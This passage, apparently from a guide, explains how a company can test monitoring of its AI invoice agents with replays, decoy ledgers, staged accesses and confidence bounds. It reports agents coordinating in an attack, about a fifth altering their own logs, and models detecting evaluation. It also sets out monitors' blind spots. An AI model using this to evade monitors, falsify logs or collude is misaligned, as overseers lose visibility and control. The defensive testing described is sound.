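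At each point in the replay, the monitor may use only the data available at that time. The invoice agent first read the second Irish ledger on 29 September. If an engineer builds the baseline from all of September and then replays September, every ledger is already in the baseline and the first-seen rule raises no alerts. The baseline should come from earlier months and grow during the replay, and the monitor should check each access against the scope in force that day.

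A known case in the log, such as the Singapore read, should appear in the results. If a rule finds nothing, Elastic advises checking whether the data it needs is arriving before concluding that nothing happened.

A rule's false-alarm rate looks lower than it really is when measured on the logs used to tune the rule. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested software that compares a coding agent's own log with one kept outside the agent. With the exemptions the researchers had named beforehand, the software wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs. After they read those logs and added exemptions, it flagged one. They then finalized all their rules before collecting 84 new logs, and the software flagged none of those, which is much better evidence of a low false-alarm rate. A company could likewise tune its rules on August's logs and measure false alarms on September's.

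### Trial operation

During a trial, the rules run on live activity and reviewers receive the alerts, but the monitor blocks nothing. Splunk lets a company run a new version of a rule in a "Testing" status while the old version stays active, so the test doesn't interrupt monitoring. The monitor should also record any action it would have taken, for example "would have held the payment file at 04:00". After a month, the financial controller can count how many of those holds would have been mistakes.

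A trial can't show how the agent reacts when the monitor starts blocking. In an SC Media commentary, Ziv Karliner, co-founder of the vendor Pillar Security, recommends testing what happens when a task is blocked, when a tool fails, and when untrusted content tries to redirect the agent. The company can try these cases on a test agent, then turn on blocking for five of its 200 finance agents before the rest.

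### Staging harmless accesses

An end-to-end test performs an action and checks that the right alert appears. Datadog's *Introducing Threatest* (2022) describes a free program that automates this. The program carries out a chosen attack technique, waits for the expected alert, and then closes it. If no alert arrives within the time limit, the program reports a failure. In Datadog's example, the limit was 15 minutes and the test passed in 104 seconds.

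These tests catch faults outside a rule's logic. Datadog's list includes a log that never reaches storage, a forwarding program without the permissions it needs, a parser that misreads the records, and a disabled rule.

The company can create a test agent from the invoice agents' template and give it harmless bait to find, which security teams call *honeytokens*. *PHANTOM* (2026) credits Spitzner with dividing honeytokens into fake accounts, artificial files, dummy database records and synthetic credentials. A decoy ledger is a set of dummy records with invented suppliers and no connection to the payment system. A marked record is a single dummy record with a unique value, such as an invented account number, that the monitor can recognise wherever it appears.

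| Staged action by the test agent | Expected signal | Log source | Time limit | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads one supplier in the decoy ledger | First-seen alert that names the ledger | Accounting application | 15 minutes | Reviewer asks the owner |
| Meets a refusal at the decoy ledger, then reads a copy elsewhere | High-severity alert that links both events | Tool gateway and both applications | 15 minutes | Pause the test agent |
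| Signs in from a company server in an unused region | Unexpected exit address | Identity provider and accounting application | 15 minutes | Revoke the test token |
| Sends invented text to a model in an unused region | Processing region outside the scope | Cloud provider's log of model requests | 30 minutes | Restore the old setting and tell compliance staff |
| Emails the marked record to a test mailbox outside the company | New pair of source and destination | Tool gateway and mail gateway | Before delivery | Hold the message |

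The company sets the time limits by how soon harm could follow. A fifteen-minute limit is fine for a ledger read at 02:14 if the bank collects the payment file at 09:00, but it is too slow to stop an email. The company can also test monitoring of storage regions by hosting the decoy ledger in a region that none of its agents use.

Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do* (2026) offers a good definition of success for the last test. Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of the vendor Coralogix, says a blocked action must have no effect outside the system, and the block must leave a complete record. His team also tries to reach the same forbidden outcome by several routes, because blocking only one leaves the outcome reachable by the others.

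After each test, somebody has to remove the decoy ledger from the agent's history, or the next read of it won't count as new. The reviewer should close the alert as a test rather than label it safe.

The company can also leave the decoy ledger in place permanently. No task needs it, so any access to it deserves attention, although a supplier search that covers every subsidiary could read it by accident. ITPro's *How to use cyber deception in your security strategy* suggests combining one or two decoy files with alerts for bulk downloads and new external shares, which give context for any access to the decoys. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has run trials of decoys against human attackers. ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and 'cyber deception' tactics* reports positive results so far and a warning about a false sense of security, which applies here because an unopened decoy shows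 only that nobody has opened it.

### Measuring coverage, detection, delay and false alarms

If a staged access raises no alert, either the record never arrived or the rule ignored it. These faults need different repairs, so the company should measure them separately. Suppose it stages 40 accesses:

| Measure | Result | A low result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage: accesses that reached the log | 38 of 40 (95%) | A gap in logging |
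| Detection: logged accesses that raised an alert | 36 of 38 (95%) | A narrow rule or a broad exclusion |
| Timeliness: alerts that arrived within the limit | 33 of 36 (92%) | A slow pipeline |
| Accesses that passed all three stages | 33 of 40 (82.5%) | |

The company would have received a timely alert about only 33 of the 40 accesses, even though the results for each stage look good on their own. An average delay would not show this, because it leaves out missed accesses.

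The company should measure its reviewers' performance separately from the monitor's. METR, a research organisation that studies AI risks, has examined monitors that check each action before it runs. According to The Indian Express, METR found that an action can fall outside the monitor's criteria, never reach the monitor, evade detection, or raise an alert that a person wrongly dismisses. To measure how often reviewers wrongly dismiss alerts, the company should stage some accesses without telling those on duty.

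The 40 tests measure coverage only for the routes that the testers thought of. For ordinary activity, the company can compare the tool gateway's log with the accounting application's. Suppose the gateway lists 12,000 calls in a month, the application lists 11,940 accesses, and 11,900 of them match. The gateway recorded 99.7% of the accesses in the application's log, and the application recorded 99.2% of the calls in the gateway's log. The 40 accesses without a matching call are more worrying than the 100 calls without a matching access, because those accesses may have come by another route. Financial auditors make the same two checks when they ask whether recorded transactions happened and whether every transaction was recorded.

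Dai and colleagues tested this on AI agents. They ran coding agents on 14 short tasks and kept a second log that recorded the traffic between each agent program and its model, and the processes the program started. They then altered copies of the agents' own logs by removing or changing an entry or adding a false one. In the test with rules fixed in advance, comparing the two logs in both directions exposed 64 of 66 alterations.

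The second log also revealed a gap that nobody had planted. In 19 of 28 runs, the log of SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, lacked tool calls that the model had made. SWE-agent had refused these calls, for instance because the model sent several at once, and had recorded neither the calls nor the refusal. The calls never ran, so no data moved, but an access monitor also needs a record of refused attempts.

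The company can't measure false alarms with staged accesses, because every staged access should raise an alert. It has to measure them during trial operation, and should report them both as a daily count and as a share of accesses.

### What 20 successful tests can show

Suppose the monitor detects all 20 of 20 staged accesses. If its true miss rate is $m$ and the tests are independent, the chance of that result is $(1-m)^{20}$. With a miss rate of 14%,

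$$0.86^{20}\approx 0.05.$$

So a monitor that misses one access in seven would still pass all 20 tests about 5% of the time. At 95% confidence, the tests rule out only miss rates above about 14%. For $n$ tests without a miss, the limit is

$$m_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

| Result | Highest miss rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 of 20 detected | 14% |
| 19 of 20 detected | 22% |
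| 59 of 59 detected | 5% |
| 299 of 299 detected | 1% |

The usual textbook formula for a confidence interval fails here. It gives a margin of error of $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is zero when the detection rate $p$ is 1, even after only 20 tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows how the formula fails on small tests of language models and recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals. For 20 detections in 20 tests, the Wilson interval includes miss rates up to about 16%. This limit is slightly higher than the one calculated above because the Wilson interval is two-sided.

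Independence is the harder condition to meet. If a simple rule detects one read of the decoy ledger, it will probably detect the next 19, so 20 identical reads amount to little more than one test. If the 20 tests consist of four kinds of access repeated five times each, and the repeats always agree, the company has four independent results and the limit is 53%. The company learns more by varying the agent, tool, action and hour than by repeating the same test.

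The company also has to set the number of tests in advance. If it finds that the monitor missed a case, repairs the rule and reruns the same tests, a perfect second score shows mainly that the repair worked on those cases.

### Why staged tests may be easier than real cases

A decoy ledger is about the easiest new resource to detect, because no agent has ever read it. But an agent's first access to a real ledger may involve one that a dozen similar agents read every night, and a peer-based score may then suppress the alert. Testers also tend to choose actions they know the logs record, and to run them one at a time when there is little other activity. Much of the published research has the same weakness, because the researchers constructed the anomalies their detectors had to find.

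One check is to run a deliberately crude detector on the same tests. *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem* (2015) used one that scores each data point by its distance from the average, and warns that benchmarks on which every method does well may be trivially easy. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an example from a benchmark for finding agents with too many permissions. On one of its six data sources, a rule that looked only at the order of the entries got a perfect score, so a good result there reflected how the data was built.

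For the invoice agents, the crude rule could be "alert on any ledger that no agent has read before". If this rule catches every staged access, the company can't tell from the tests whether the peer-based scores work. It should add harder cases. For example, with the data owner's consent, it could have an agent make its first read of a real, low-sensitivity ledger that other invoice agents already use.

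A script can carry out most staged accesses, which tests the logs and rules but not the agent. Tests that involve a model are harder to interpret. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in real use. A ledger named "DECOY" would make a test easy to detect. One well-behaved run is also weak evidence, because an agent's behavior varies from run to run.

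### Arora's four blind spots

Even a monitor that passes every staged test misses some behaviour. Chetan Arora, the Monash University academic who commented on the Medicare case, told The Indian Express that current systems are particularly likely to miss four kinds of behaviour.

| Blind spot | Missing evidence | Additional control |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, persistent attempts | A link between events in separate runs | Totals over several months for refusals, new resources and data sent |
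| Coordination among agents | The messages and shared files that connect them | A combined log, with alerts for groups as well as single agents |
| Edited logs | The original entries | A second log that the agent can't change |
| Authorised tools used for unintended purposes | The reason for each call and its consequences | A task reference on each call, and a check of the result against trusted records |

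Access attempts spread over months, like the gradual expansion of a baseline, don't make any single day look unusual. Three refused requests in three months mean little individually, but a quarterly list of refusals would show that all three concerned payroll. To test whether it would notice such a pattern, the company can add a few marked refusals to a copy of a quarter's logs and replay the copy.

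The roughly 700 OpenAI agents that took part in the Hugging Face attack were dangerous because they coordinated. Arora says none looked suspicious individually. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests combining agents' logs to identify undesirable communication between them. A harmless test is to have one test agent pass the marked record to another, which then sends it to the test mailbox. The alert should name the ledger the record came from, not just the second agent.

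Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, argue that it would be impractically expensive for a bank to record every model call, reasoning step and message between agents, and that other companies hold much of the data and don't share it. It makes sense to start by logging the channels through which agents can reach each other or the outside world. When agents deal with another company's agents, the contract should specify who keeps which records, since neither company can reconstruct the whole exchange alone.

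Arora says investigators of the Hugging Face attack found that roughly a fifth of the agents had tried to alter the logs of their own actions. Tamper-evident storage doesn't help when an entry is false from the start. Dai and colleagues made a coding agent's software falsify its log as it ran, and the software's own hash chain still verified on all 28 runs. Having language models read the logs was not much better. One model identified 49% of altered logs and wrongly suspected 5% of genuine ones, while another identified 85% but suspected 42% of the genuine ones. The company can test its own comparison by deleting an entry from a copy of a log and checking that the mismatch raises an alert.

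Misuse of authorised tools is the hardest of the four to detect from access records, because the agent, tool and ledger are all familiar. Assaraf notes that an agent can receive only success codes and still do harm, so he also tracks the consequences of its actions. For the invoice agent, a separate program could compare each account number in the payment file with the supplier's confirmed details. Karliner would let such an agent read financial records and propose corrections, but would require separate authorisation to change a supplier's bank details or issue a payment. Arora says a monitoring system "can only be as good as the boundary it checks against", and both of these controls depend on somebody having decided what the tool is for.

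### When to test again

A test result applies to the system the company tested. Karliner recommends repeating the relevant tests whenever models, tools, integrations or permissions change materially. A change to the monitor is an equally good reason to repeat them.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or prompt | Tests in which the agent itself acts, several times each |
| New tool | Coverage of its calls, refusals and data paths |
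| New ledger | A first read and a refused read, to check that the log contains its code |
| New permission, host or region | Refusal and region tests |
| New logging system or parser | Every staged test, and the comparison between logs |
| New rule or exclusion | A replay, then the staged tests for that rule |

Logging can also break without any change that the company knows about. A scheduled read of the decoy ledger every morning would reveal a broken logging pipeline within about a day. It would also help the company tell whether a lack of alerts means that nothing happened or that the monitor failed, which was unclear when the observer ran for 12 days without raising an alert. However, the daily read adds almost nothing to the estimate of the miss rate because it repeats the same test.

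*Auditable Agents* covers what happens when logs are missing, which many test plans leave out. The company can test this by disconnecting the test agent's log for an hour. The monitor should report the lost feed, and actions that depend on the log, such as releasing a payment file, should wait.

### Acceptance criteria for an auditor

Zhao calls a claim auditable if it specifies, before anyone looks at the evidence, the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our monitor detects new access" does not meet this standard, so an auditor cannot check it. A company could instead claim that, from 1 to 31 October, version 7 of its rules raised an alert within 15 minutes of every first access to a ledger by any of its 200 invoice agents.

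One confirmed first access without an alert contradicts that claim. Supporting it is much harder because the auditor needs evidence that the logs captured every access. Zhao proves that this is impossible if all the evidence comes from the party under audit. For example, two versions of October could have identical agent logs, even though the logs are complete in one version and the agent's software left out an access that raised no alert in the other. An auditor who has only those logs can't tell which version occurred, so the verdict should be "undecidable". A log from the accounting application, which a different team runs, could distinguish the two versions.

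Rao and colleagues found that practitioners still lack trusted standards for monitoring AI systems, so the company has to set its own limits. For the invoice agents, they might be:

| Criterion | Condition for passing | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | No unexplained mismatch between the two logs in a month | Exports from the gateway team and the accounting team |
| Detection | No miss in 59 varied tests | A dated test plan and the alerts |
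| Delay | At least 57 of the 59 alerts within the time limit | Timestamps from the application and the monitor |
| False alarms | No more than ten a day on average, over a trial that includes a quarter-end | Alerts with reviewers' labels |
| Response | A revoked test token stops working within ten minutes, and a paused payment run resumes without duplicates | Records of the drill |
| Validity | No material change since the last relevant test | Change records |

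If the monitor catches all 59 test accesses, its highest plausible miss rate is 5%, at least for accesses that resemble the tests. If one miss is allowed, the same limit requires 93 tests. If three days of logs are missing, the auditor should report those days as undecidable, not as a pass, and report the loss of the logs as a separate failure.

An auditor may want an AI agent to help read the logs. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) argues that two agents built on the same model count as one opinion when they agree, because they may share faults. The auditor's agent should therefore use a different model from the invoice agent and work from logs that the invoice agent's own software didn't write.
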